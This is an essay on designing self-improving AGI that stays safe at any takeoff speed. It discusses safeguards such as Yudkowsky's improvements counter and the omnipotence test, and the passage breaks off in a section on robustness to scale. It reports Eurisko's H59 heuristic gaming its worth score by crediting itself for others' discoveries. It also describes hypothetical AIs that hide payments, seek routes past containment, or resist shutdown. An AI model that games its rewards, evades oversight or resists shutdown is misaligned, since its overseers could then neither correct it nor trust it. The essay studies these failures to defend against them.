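# Designing AGI that stays safe however fast it improves itself

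## Self-improvement and the three meanings of speed

In recursive self-improvement, an artificial intelligence (AI) system improves itself or builds its successor, and the improved system then makes the next improvement. This process is a central concern in the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, because each round may leave operators with a system more capable than the one they last examined. Nobody can predict how long the rounds would take, and expectations for the whole process range from decades to hours. A laboratory that expects it to take years rather than hours can plan to watch, test and correct its system along the way.

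### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers who quote the passage often omit this condition, but the filmmaker James Barrat includes it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham,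 Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces its popularity, and plausibly its origin, to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) showed that the argument needs a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis fails, a 10% gain in intelligence in one generation might yield 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then level off about 21% above its starting point, however many generations followed. Chalmers still finds the thesis plausible, because fairly small differences in design ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design, as when Turing helped create the computer while the average person designs nothing comparable.

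If the thesis is true, we have reason to expect each machine to design a better one, but the thesis doesn't imply whether a generation lasts a decade or an afternoon.

### Takeoff and the dispute over its speed

Researchers call the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it a "takeoff". A takeoff is usually called hard, or fast, if it takes hours to weeks, and slow if it takes years. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Scott Alexander, who reports this definition in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, puts the present doubling time at about 25 years, so even this slow takeoff would involve growth about six times as fast as today's. Economic output may also be the wrong measure. *Artificial General Intelligence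 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that the acceleration happens inside AI laboratories before much of it reaches the economy.

The best-known dispute about speed began on a blog in 2008, between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) later named the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability a system gains by using the ability it already has to develop faster hardware and better algorithms. Humanity's gains from farming, science and computers compounded even though people could not enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself, so Yudkowsky expects its abilities to grow much faster.

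Hanson's counterexample, in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse for the first time, along with hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later it had lost most of its funding and dispersed, and its tools had never made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson argues that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. On this view, AI speeds up the whole economy gradually, and no single system gets far ahead of the rest. "Gradually" is relative here, since Hanson has predicted a world economy that doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. Yudkowsky answered that the decisive factor is how quickly a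 competitor's output feeds back into its own resources or structure, and that Engelbart's team had too little of this feedback.

Neither precedent is strong evidence about self-improving AI, because Engelbart's tools could not redesign their users and evolution had no designer working on its own brain. A third camp expects neither outcome because it thinks lasting bottlenecks will hold back progress whatever role AI plays in research.

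### A worked example

People who agree on almost everything can still predict very different speeds, as a short calculation shows. Suppose the first doubling of an AI system's capability takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before, where *r* is constant. Ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, then take 12 × (1 − *r*¹⁰) / (1 − *r*) months, or 120 months if *r* is 1.

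| Multiple *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 14.4 months | 62 months | 312 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months |
| 0.8 | 9.6 months | 1.6 months | 54 months |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 17 hours | 24 months |

The first year is the same in the top and bottom rows, but a thousandfold gain takes 26 years in the top row and two years in the bottom one. Early observation is of limited help in telling such cases apart. After two doublings, a multiple of 1 and a multiple of 0.8 differ by only ten weeks, and measurements of AI capability are not precise enough to detect that.

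When the multiple is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When it is below 1, the times shrink so quickly that their sum stays finite. Any number of doublings fits into 60 months at a multiple of 0.8, and into 24 months at 0.5. Even small differences near 1 have large effects over many doublings. A hundred doublings take just under 20 years at 0.95 and about 2,610 years at 1.05.

Cunningham and colleagues reach the same dividing line from the economics of research. They use an elasticity, which is the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when the level already reached rises by 1%. If the elasticity is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls toward zero; if it is exactly 1, growth is exponential; and if it is above 1, growth accelerates even with no added input from outside. For a constant elasticity ε, the two descriptions are equivalent, with *r* = 2^(1−ε), so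 the bottom row of the table corresponds to an elasticity of 2.

The speed of self-improvement depends as much on the delay in the feedback loop as on the loop's strength. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron produced 1.0006 new ones on average, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the further breakdown of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had multiplied by the same factor, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could calculate this beforehand because physicists already understood neutrons and uranium, far better than anyone understands how AI algorithms improve.

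Current estimates do not determine the multiple either. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would accelerate on its own if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI capability, raised research productivity by 15%. They roughly estimate 9% for recent models and think the figure is rising. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), rapid growth in capability is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-sustaining loop. More chips and staff can produce rapid growth without one, and progress may still look slow when a loop has just become self-sustaining.

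### What keeps the formula from coming true

At a multiple of 0.5, the 36th doubling takes 0.9 milliseconds, enough time for a three-gigahertz processor to complete fewer than three million cycles and for light to travel about 275 kilometres. The formula shouldn't be taken literally that far, because for each doubling the system has to find a change, build the new version and confirm that it is better.

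Much of that work consists of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went into experiments, and 10% into final training runs. If an AI has ideas a thousand times faster but each experiment takes as long as before, the experiments will soon limit the speed of progress. A similar limit applies when AI can improve only one part of a process. Suppose two necessary steps each use half the computing power, and AI eliminates the computing needed for the first. The total falls by half, and it can't fall further until something improves the second step.

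Chips set another limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates that the largest training runs can grow roughly 10,000-fold before they reach limits on power and other inputs. Chip production, data and hardware delays are further obstacles. But a system can make its first gains without new factories, by rewriting its own software or obtaining more existing hardware. Yudkowsky adds that a capable agent, unlike a pile of uranium, will look for ways around whatever slows it down.

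Physical limits rule out an endless series of ever-shorter doublings, but they do not settle how short the interval between improvements could be in practice. Retraining a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks, while editing the program that directs a finished model can take minutes. Until operators know which kind of change will matter most, they will not know the shortest interval to prepare for.

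### Time, size and number

In this debate, "speed" conflates three quantities: the time per change, the size of each change and the number of changes. Chalmers distinguishes a "speed explosion", in which faster processors shorten the design cycle, from an intelligence explosion, in which each designer is better than the last. He also credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with describing what one might call a "population explosion", a rapid increase in the number of artificial researchers. A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion can each occur without the other, and a safety measure that works against one may be useless against the other.

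The first meaning of speed is the time per change. If a committee of experts must review every change to a system and needs five working days for each, it can keep up with one change a month. If the system proposes one an hour, either the queue grows without end or changes take effect unreviewed, and wiser experts would not help. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the problem with history running at ten times its actual pace. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours, but the people who must resolve it would think and confer no faster.

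A safety measure can also fail because a change is too large, even when there is plenty of time. Suppose operators have a year to run each new version through a fixed set of tests for dangerous abilities. The tests still cover nearly everything the system can do after a small change, but a large change may give it an ability that nobody thought to write a test for, and more time to run the same tests would not help find it.

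*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how AI developers might restrain themselves, applies this distinction to risk. Its "state hazard" comes from keeping a model at some level of capability in operation and grows every month. Its "step hazard" comes from training a more capable model whose properties are still unknown and grows with each gain in capability. Taking twice as long over the same gain doubles the months in which state hazard accrues and does not by itself reduce the step hazard. Going slowly helps only through what people learn about safety in the meantime.

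The number of changes matters because small risks add up. Suppose an automatic check runs instantly, and each change has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful and passing anyway. The chance of at least one such failure is about 1% over ten changes and 63% over a thousand, however long they take. The number of changes could rise steeply even if no single change came sooner or was any larger. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that, on the trends of early 2025, the population of AI systems available for research could grow 25-fold a year.

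Reducing speed in one of the three senses often increases it in another. A system can achieve a thousandfold gain in 24 months through ten changes that each double its capability, or through a thousand changes of about 0.7% each. The small changes suit the fixed set of tests much better. But they give the committee an average of 17.5 hours per change instead of more than two months, and they raise the risk from the automatic check from 1% to 63%.

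### May safety rest on an estimate of speed?

Someone who designs safeguards for a self-improving system therefore has to decide whether safety can depend on an estimate of speed. A bridge engineer estimates the heaviest traffic, adds a margin and builds to that figure. An AGI developer who expects monthly changes could likewise rely on the committee and do without anything stricter, but the margin would have to be very wide, since ten years is nearly 90,000 times as long as an hour. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz rejects both plans that need more time than they may get and plans that have no fallback if the crucial events come late.

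The alternative is a speed-independent measure, which works however fast self-improvement proceeds. It has to hold if changes come faster, if each change is larger and if there are many more of them. The committee, the fixed tests and the automatic check each fail at least one of these conditions. A developer could meet all three by forbidding self-modification, but would lose every improvement it would have brought. It is harder to find a design that meets them and still lets the system improve.

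## The improvements counter of 2001

Yudkowsky (2001) proposed an early safeguard for self-improving AGI, a counter that stops a system from improving itself after a fixed number of changes. The proposal appears in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length plan for "Friendly" AI, meaning AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them, even after it has improved far beyond human intelligence. The counter takes up only a few pages, and Yudkowsky calls it makeshift, but it is simple enough that we can determine exactly where it succeeds and where it fails.

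### Two kinds of caution

Yudkowsky uses the example of a toll bridge to explain what a careful designer should assume about the speed of self-improvement. People forecasting the bridge's revenue are conservative if they assume half the expected traffic, while its engineers are conservative if they assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks.

Caution about AI splits in the same way. A careful forecaster hesitates to predict anything dramatic and so guesses that self-improvement will be slow. A careful engineer prepares for the heaviest load, which here means a system that changes quickly, drastically and without help. Yudkowsky sets the two out side by side, in a table that includes these contrasts:

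| | Cautious forecast | Cautious design assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Improvement is slow and needs human help or real-world experience | Improvement is rapid, with no human input |
| Start of takeoff | Near human-level intelligence | Possible before the system has general intelligence |
| Length of takeoff | Months or years | Weeks or hours |
| Change in the system | Minor | Drastic |
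| Mistakes | Someone can always pull the plug | The first version must contain no unrecoverable error |

A developer may expect takeoff to last ten years and still want a system that would stay safe if it lasted an afternoon. A system designed for a fast takeoff should also be safe in a slow one, just as a bridge built for tanks can carry minivans, but the reverse may not hold. For some other dangers, Yudkowsky accepts an ordinary safety margin, with one layer of protection against twice the expected trouble and a second against ten times as much, but estimates of takeoff speed differ by far more than a factor of ten.

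The bridge comparison is incomplete, though. Unlike a lighter load on a bridge, a slow takeoff adds risks, because it gives people years to steal, copy or misuse the system. A design that would survive a takeoff of one afternoon could still fail in the fifth year of a slow one.

A second argument for the right-hand column concerns the stakes. An AI that runs a city's traffic is responsible for a few million lives, while one that can build advanced technology on its own could affect billions. Yudkowsky reckons that, on a strict count of lives, a 0.1% chance of the second should weigh as much as the certainty of the first. He doesn't accept this arithmetic as a strict rule, but he still concludes that designers should consider how much is at stake as well as how likely an outcome is. He also thought a very rapid takeoff was the most probable outcome, so his design assumption matched his forecast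 and didn't require guarding against something he considered unlikely.

Yudkowsky admits that a designer can make assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible. If the system is stupid enough when the takeoff begins, he doubts that any programming or training could give it values that would last into superhuman intelligence. He advises overdesigning wherever it takes little effort and not giving up too soon, since protection may be easier than it looks. For instance, he would require a system's Friendliness to survive radiation that flips bits in its memory, because values too fragile for that would probably not survive a redesign of the system's mind either. He leaves the designer to judge how conservative to be. Yudkowsky later took the same attitude to its extreme in the omnipotence test, a thought experiment about what a system would do if it suddenly had unlimited knowledge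 and power.

### Counting improvements instead of hours

The counter is one way to achieve what Yudkowsky calls a controlled ascent, a temporary delay in self-improvement while the programmers catch up on safety. He thinks a delay may be necessary because when takeoff becomes possible depends on the system's computing power and how well it rewrites its own code, not on how much safety work the programmers have finished. The longer AI takes to develop, the more computing power will be available when it arrives, so takeoff could begin at a lower level of intelligence and then run faster.

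His example is a primitive self-improving program that makes 1,000 improvements on an average day. An improvement might be a new rule, a better version of an old one, a successful parameter adjustment or a discovery. In the simplest version of the safeguard, the program pages the programmers, saves its state and shuts down if it makes 50,000 improvements within 24 hours.

This version still contains a clock, and the clock is a weakness. A program that made 49,000 improvements a day would never set it off, although it would be running at 49 times its normal pace and would make nearly 18 million improvements in a year. Yudkowsky then describes a more general version without the 24-hour window, which counts the improvements that no programmer has yet validated. To validate them, a programmer presses a switch or types a command that approves everything up to, say, half an hour ago, and those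 improvements no longer count toward the limit. The full scheme has four thresholds:

| Unvalidated improvements | Response |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | The programmers receive a preliminary alert |
| 50,000 | The system stops trying to improve itself but keeps running |
| 51,000 | The system saves its state and shuts down |
| 51,050 | Separate emergency code saves the state and shuts the system down |

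The first response, at 50,000 improvements, is deliberately mild. An immediate shutdown would be an overreaction to what is almost certainly a false alarm, and a system that keeps running can still communicate with its programmers. The next threshold is 1,000 higher to allow for automatic learning that may continue after the halt. If the count passes 51,000, the halt has not worked. The last threshold, 50 improvements later, covers the case in which the system should have shut itself down but did not.

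In ordinary use the limits would rarely matter. Programmers who validate at the end of each working day would keep the count near 1,000. If they all left for two weeks, 14,000 improvements would accumulate at the normal pace, which would trigger an alert on the tenth day but fall far short of triggering a halt. If they were watching the program make 10,000 improvements an hour and saw no reason to slow it down, they could validate repeatedly and let it run. The counter therefore limits only how far the program can change unsupervised. Yudkowsky thinks this is useful even without the threat of a takeoff, since a program left running overnight shouldn't be unrecognisable in the morning.

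He also insists that the program compare the count with the limit at every improvement and not once an hour. At the normal pace an hourly check would seem ample, because only about 42 improvements occur between one check and the next. At higher speeds it is useless:

| Pace | Alert at 10,000 | Halt at 50,000 | Improvements in one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | After 10 days | After 50 days | 42 |
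| One per second | After 2.8 hours | After 13.9 hours | 3,600 |
| One per millisecond | After 10 seconds | After 50 seconds | 3.6 million |

At one improvement per millisecond, the system halts after 50 seconds if the counter is checked at every improvement. If it is checked hourly, 3.6 million improvements could pass first, which is 72 times the limit. Anyone who chooses an hourly check is estimating the system's top speed, perhaps without noticing. Checking at every improvement makes that estimate unnecessary and takes almost no computation, since the computer only has to add one to a number and compare it with the limit.

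The process halts without a programmer's help, which matters because no programmer could do anything useful in the 40 seconds between the alert and the halt. The review committee imagined earlier had to approve changes as fast as they arrived. The counter needs people only to restart the process, and they can take a day or a year to do that, so the design still works as the time per change gets shorter.

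### What the counter misses

The counter does much worse against large changes. Yudkowsky concedes that a simple count will miss a takeoff that shows only in the quality of the improvements, or one that finishes within the first 50,000 improvements. He estimates that the counter provides 90% of the possible protection for 10% of the effort, but gives no calculation for these figures.

How much the system can change within a limit of 50,000 improvements depends on the size of each one. If each improvement raised its capability by 0.001% and the gains compounded, 50,000 of them would make it about 65% more capable. At 0.01% each, they would make it nearly 150 times as capable. The limit represents fifty days of normal work, and it is reasonable only if improvements during a takeoff are about as small as those before it. The designer therefore has to estimate how large the system's changes will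 be instead of how fast it will change. Lowering the limit helps against many small improvements but not against a single large one, because each improvement adds one to the count regardless of its size.

The counter only partly limits the number of changes. It caps how many can accumulate without review, but each validation permits up to 50,000 more. If each improvement has an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing hidden damage, the risk is about 5% over one full allowance and about 39% over ten, unless the programmers find the damage when they review the changes. The counter can't ensure that they review them carefully. At 10,000 improvements an hour, one programmer has about a third of a second for each, so a programmer who presses the switch can confirm little more than that the system still seems all right.

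Another problem is that some improvements never register as improvements. Yudkowsky mentions "invisible" or "obscure" ones that accumulate in hidden parts of the system, and hopes that a sufficiently mature AI would point them out to the programmers. A primitive AI could not do this. It also could not be relied on to leave the counter alone, as a self-modifying program had shown two decades earlier.

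### Eurisko

The program was Eurisko, which *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes in detail. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built it to discover new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb, in fields from mathematics to chip design. It treated its heuristics like any other concepts, so one heuristic could alter another or create a new one. Each heuristic had a "worth" of up to 1,000 that rose or fell with its track record.

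Eurisko's best-known success was in a wargame where each player designs a fleet of futuristic ships within a budget. Most entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons, and it won. The organisers changed the rules to close the loopholes, but Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new fleet. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the first victory and the program 40%, because he had gone through its results every morning, removing heuristics he judged invalid and rewarding those he liked.

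The trouble came from H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced. Its worth soon climbed to 999. Lenat and his colleagues examined it with some excitement but couldn't see why it was so valuable. Eventually they found that whenever another part of the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. It could do this because Eurisko recorded which heuristic had created what. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, every concept at first listed Lenat as its creator, and more and more listed heuristics instead as the program ran.

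This kind of cheating proved hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might have added there. He finally set aside a small section of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify. In another case, Eurisko produced a heuristic saying that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. Lenat did not have to fix this bug, because that heuristic happened to be among the first Eurisko deleted.

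An improvements counter would have caught neither fault. H59 would have added one to the count. In mathematics, Eurisko considered about 1,000 new concepts in 500 hours, or two an hour. Even if every one had counted as an improvement, the count would have taken nearly three years to reach 50,000. Lenat's morning review was a far stricter check, but it depended on the program being slow, because at one improvement per millisecond, a twelve-hour night would have produced 43 million for him to review.

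Yudkowsky says that when Lenat switched on Eurisko, the world was safe from a hard takeoff only because one was impossible. He grants that the danger was tiny and that by 2001 it seemed absurd even to raise it, but he objects that, as far as he knows, nobody had considered it. By contrast, before the first atomic test, physicists seriously considered whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, although the odds were allegedly only three in a million. The calculations that ruled this out appear in a 1946 paper. Lenat's own account suggests that Eurisko was nowhere near a takeoff, since its attempts to modify the code that controlled it always produced bugs.

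For decades, nearly all the evidence for EURISKO's results was Lenat's own account. In 2009, the programmer who started the online discussion *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* knew of nobody who had confirmed Lenat's results. The source code turned up in Stanford's archives only after Lenat's death, and *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that an enthusiast has since run the program almost unchanged.

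### A safeguard that the system endorses

Protected code was enough for Eurisko, and Yudkowsky thinks it would probably be enough in the early stages of any AI. He rejects it as a long-term solution because he is designing for a system that can eventually understand and rewrite all of itself, including the parts that hold its goals. Protecting a section would prevent the system from ever improving it.

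The counter has the same problem in a worse form, because it serves no purpose that the system knows of. Without any malice, a system tidying its own code might find an undocumented routine that switches off self-improvement, take it for a bug and delete it. A more advanced system might notice that something had shut it down for eight hours and ask whether that was bad. Yudkowsky expects the counter to work only if it halts the system well before this stage, and he thinks a limit of fifty normal days' improvements would probably do that.

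Past that stage, he concludes, "safeguards must be cooperative", meaning that the system's own goals must give it a reason to keep them. For a primitive program, the whole counter can be ordinary code. For a system of intermediate ability, the halt at 50,000 and the shutdown at 51,000 become goals, and only the emergency shutdown at 51,050 remains plain code. For a system that knows all its own code, only a goal will work. Programmers may keep a hidden backup, but only if the system would agree, on discovering it later, that its earlier self had been fallible enough to need one. How to make an AI endorse such a pause became a separate research problem.

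Yudkowsky suspects that a system that fully understood why it should stop and wait would usually have values sound enough to get through a takeoff at any speed. If so, the pause would work best in the systems that need it least, but he responds that a system can accept a request to slow down, recognizing that it may be mistaken about itself, long before it could work out the reasons unaided. Controlled ascent is for the stage between these two points. It stops being useful once an AI can predict everything its programmers would say, because waiting for them would teach it nothing more.

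### Which ideas survived

Yudkowsky later declared everything he had written up to 2002 completely obsolete, which includes the counter. In his essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he compares his early plans for building AI to loading a gun and putting it to his own head.

Much of what changed was his view of how a system should modify itself. When the programmer proposed rebuilding Eurisko in *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, Yudkowsky objected that Friendly AI requires precise self-modification, which in turn requires a precise theory of the intelligence doing the modifying. He saw Eurisko as a first step down the opposite path, on which people throw together whatever works until something takes off. He had designed the counter for programs of that kind. It lets a system make up to 50,000 poorly understood changes before somebody looks, but if self-modification has to be precise from the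 beginning, it should allow none.

The idea that an advanced AI must itself want its safeguards remained after the counter was dropped, as did the engineer's kind of caution. Yudkowsky still expected a fast takeoff but became more explicit that his case for safety did not depend on one. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he treats a one-week takeoff as plausible and adds that the core argument would hold just as well if it took two years.

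## The omnipotence test and the dispute over it

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press), Yudkowsky (2008) argues for designing AGI without relying on an estimate of how fast it will improve. He assumes only that, for all anyone knows, an AI could suddenly become far more intelligent. He argues that research on keeping AI friendly must therefore start years before anyone builds AGI, because the techniques take years to develop and nobody can count on a warning. The techniques must also meet a higher standard, because a safeguard that restrains a system of roughly human ability may fail against a far more intelligent one.

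Under this standard, a designer may not assume that programmers can monitor the AI, rewrite it against its will, threaten it with superior military force, or keep control of a button that rewards it. As in 2001, the designer should also assume that the AI can change all of its own code. Yudkowsky considers only one protection indispensable, that the AI does not want to hurt people. He allows other precautions but thinks none is secure without it.

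Yudkowsky assumes that jumps can be of any size partly out of the engineer's caution described earlier, and partly because he still thinks large jumps are likely. He adds that the assumption discourages people from building AI they don't understand. A reader who rejects the forecast of large jumps can still accept the other two reasons. Yudkowsky applies the same caution where slow improvement is more dangerous, and would require a plan to work even if the AI stays near human level for years.

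He thinks the slow progress of AI research is not evidence of a slow takeoff. He compares this mistake to confusing the speed of physics research with the speed of nuclear reactions. The first reactor took years to build, but once it was running, events inside it happened on the timescale of neutrons.

### The test

Yudkowsky turned this standard into a thought experiment in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a 2016 article for the explanatory website Arbital. He asks developers to imagine that their system suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome just by choosing it. The design passes if the system would still do what people want, or would at least avoid catastrophe or fail safely. If it might act destructively, the developers should treat that as a bug, however unlikely it is that the system will ever have such power.

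Developers apply this test to their own reasoning, since it can't be run on a machine. They look for every step at which safety depends on the system not knowing something or not being able to do something. Suppose a company lets an AI manage its payments and considers this safe because the AI has no access to the audit log. The company would have to imagine that the AI gains access. If the AI would then use the log to hide payments, its lack of access was the only safeguard.

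The test covers two of the three quantities lumped together as "speed". It assumes an instant change of the maximum size, but it considers only one such change. A system that passes today might rewrite itself a thousand times. Developers would have to repeat the test for every successor, and even a small chance of error each time would add up.

### Programmers with a pause button

Yudkowsky's own example compares two ways to stop a system whose power grows unexpectedly. In one, programmers watch the system and press a pause button. In the other, the system detects that it has gained an ability its operators have not yet examined and approved, and it suspends itself until they have.

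The button works only if the programmers react faster than the system changes. Suppose they need ten minutes to notice a gain, agree that it matters and press the button:

| Time in which capability doubles | Gain before the programmers pause the system |
|---|---|
| One month | 0.016% |
| One day | 0.5% |
| One hour | 12% |
| One minute | About 1,000-fold |

The button is adequate in the top two rows. Several years without a sharp gain would make it look even better, but they would show only how fast the system had changed so far. Anyone who relies on the button is estimating the fastest the system can change, as is anyone who checks the improvements counter once an hour.

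A system that suspends itself doesn't need such an estimate. Unlike the counter, it can also stop after a single large change, because Yudkowsky's rule is that it should pause whenever it has a new capability that no programmer has approved for use.

The hard part is now detecting abilities that nobody thought to list, including ones that arrive gradually. If the system's skill at persuasion grew by 1% a day, no single day would look unusual, but after a year it would be about 38 times as persuasive. The detector would therefore have to compare the system with the last version that people approved, not with yesterday's. Yudkowsky asks only that the system notice that something strange has happened and save itself to disk. It doesn't have to understand the change or use sudden power well. The programmers can then take as long as they like, although extra time may not help them understand an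 ability far beyond their own. One mistaken approval would also defeat the arrangement.

He recommends the same approach for the system's plans. Blacklisting forbids what developers know to be bad, while whitelisting allows only what they have approved. Suppose a system can think of 10,000 plans, 1% of them harmful, and a blacklist catches 99.9% of the harmful ones. On average, 0.1 harmful plans get through. If a jump in ability raises the number of plans to ten million and the percentages stay the same, 100 harmful plans get through. In practice the blacklist would probably do worse, because developers wrote it with familiar plans in mind. A whitelist of 500 plans would still allow only those 500 after the jump.

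Whitelisting has its own weakness, because an approved action can become more powerful while its description stays the same. Operators who approved "send an email to a customer" when the system wrote like an average clerk did not mean to approve emails that hardly anyone can resist. The approval would have to cover the level of skill as well as the type of action.

### Barriers as a second line of defence

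The self-suspending system is an example of a broader rule. According to Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, developers should design an AGI so that it never comes into conflict with its operators. Under this principle, a developer who wants to keep a system off the internet should first build one that wouldn't try to do anything online even if it had a connection, rather than start by disconnecting its computers.

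Otherwise the system may search for a way out while the developer hopes that it finds nothing. The developer would have to block every route, including those that no human has imagined. One far-fetched possibility in the article is a computer that produces mobile phone signals by carefully timing its memory use. Even a search that finds nothing counts as a bug, because it uses the developer's computing power to look for ways to defeat the developer's own precautions.

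Barriers still have a place as a fallback. Nuclear power plants have concrete containment shells, but operators do not deliberately cause a meltdown just because they expect the shell to hold. Yudkowsky would have developers first assume that every barrier will fail and design a system that stays harmless anyway. They should then assume that this design has failed and add barriers, such as a Faraday cage to block radio signals. They may rely on estimates of what the system can really do only at this later stage.

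The order matters because barriers get weaker as the system gets stronger. Suppose a design has a 5% chance of being dangerously flawed, and a barrier stops a flawed system 80% of the time. The chance of disaster is then 1%. After a large jump in ability, the barrier may stop nothing, which would raise the chance to 5%. If a developer had neglected the design and relied on the barrier, and the system was certain to attempt an escape, the same jump would raise the chance of disaster from 20% to 100%.

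Arbital acknowledges that building a system that doesn't search for ways around its operators is a major open problem. If an AI looks for any way to fetch coffee and is clever enough, it will also look for ways to stop people from shutting it down before it gets the coffee.

### The insurance argument

Supporters of the test tend to conflate two arguments with different premises. One is that a speed-independent design is like insurance, worth having if the chance of a fast takeoff, multiplied by the harm the design would prevent in one, exceeds the design's cost.

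Estimates of that chance vary widely, even among people who expect a slow takeoff. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, recalls that Christiano put the chance of a hard takeoff at 30% in 2018. In 2022 Christiano said he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics. He later lost the bet. MacAskill, responding to Bensinger, guesses that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring three to five years' worth of progress at current rates. He puts the probability of much larger explosions at 10–20%.

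To see what these numbers imply, suppose a speed-independent design would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points if takeoff is fast and make no difference if it is slow. Suppose also that the design delays a careful developer, which raises the risk by three points because someone less careful may build AGI first.

| Chance of a fast takeoff | Reduction in risk from the design | Net effect after the cost of delay |
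|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 points | 2.8 points worse |
| 10% | 2 points | 1 point worse |
| 15% | 3 points | No difference |
| 20% | 4 points | 1 point better |
| 30% | 6 points | 3 points better |
| 50% | 10 points | 7 points better |

On these assumptions, the break-even point lies in the middle of MacAskill's range. The insurance argument therefore relies on an estimate of speed to justify a design that does not need one. A rough estimate such as "at least 15%" is enough here, but the argument gives no reason to adopt the design to someone who is confident that the chance is 1%.

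A robust plan can also be worse than a fragile one. Suppose a fragile plan has a 60% chance of success in a slow takeoff and none in a fast one, while a robust plan has a 10% chance in either. If the chance of a slow takeoff is 75%, the fragile plan has a 45% chance of success overall and the robust plan 10%. The risk of a fast takeoff is a reason to add protection against it, but only a weak reason to give up a plan that works much better in a slow one.

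The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the design is useless in a slow takeoff. If it also reduced the risk by just two points in that case, its total benefit at a 10% chance of fast takeoff would be 3.8 points, enough to outweigh its drawbacks.

### The diagnostic argument

Yudkowsky's other argument gives a reason to expect such a benefit regardless of how likely a fast takeoff is. Suppose NASA discovered that an alignment of four planets would crash its software and make a rocket's engines explode. Even if its engineers expected no such alignment for a hundred years, they would conclude that the program had a major bug, because a correct program does not blow up the rocket, and a failure in one specific case shows that the program is handling some general case wrongly.

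This inference is good when the cause of the rare failure is also at work in ordinary conditions. The crash might come from code that divides by the difference between two angles and fails when they are equal. Planets seldom line up, but other angles in the same program may match every week. But any bridge would collapse under a billion tonnes, so an engineer learns nothing from that about how well a bridge carries lorries.

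Harmful motives are like the faulty division. An AI that would hide payments if it had access to the audit log has that disposition now, and it will act on it whenever an ordinary mistake by the company gives it that access, even without a takeoff. The inference is weaker for a system with good aims whose methods break down in conditions far outside those its developers prepared for. Yudkowsky can reply that such a system only has to stop, just as a lift should stay where it is if fifty people get in, even though it doesn't need to be able to carry them.

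The NASA example is persuasive partly because a software bug sounds easy to fix. If the fix took five years and was likely to introduce new bugs, the engineers might reasonably launch the rocket and note the date of the alignment. The diagnostic argument can show that a design is flawed, but whether the flaw is worth fixing depends on what else the developers could do with the time, so the insurance calculation still applies.

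Developers may also be unable to tell whether a design passes. Yudkowsky counts a lack of assured reliability as a failure, and nobody can work out what a large neural network would do with unlimited power. By that standard every large model fails, so a pass or fail result can't help a developer choose between two of them. A list of the assumptions each model's safety depends on would be more useful.

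### Robustness to scale

In 2018 the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant gave a more detailed version of the requirement, which he called robustness to scale. A proposal is robust if it keeps working, or at least fails gracefully, when the system's abilities change. He distinguishes three kinds:

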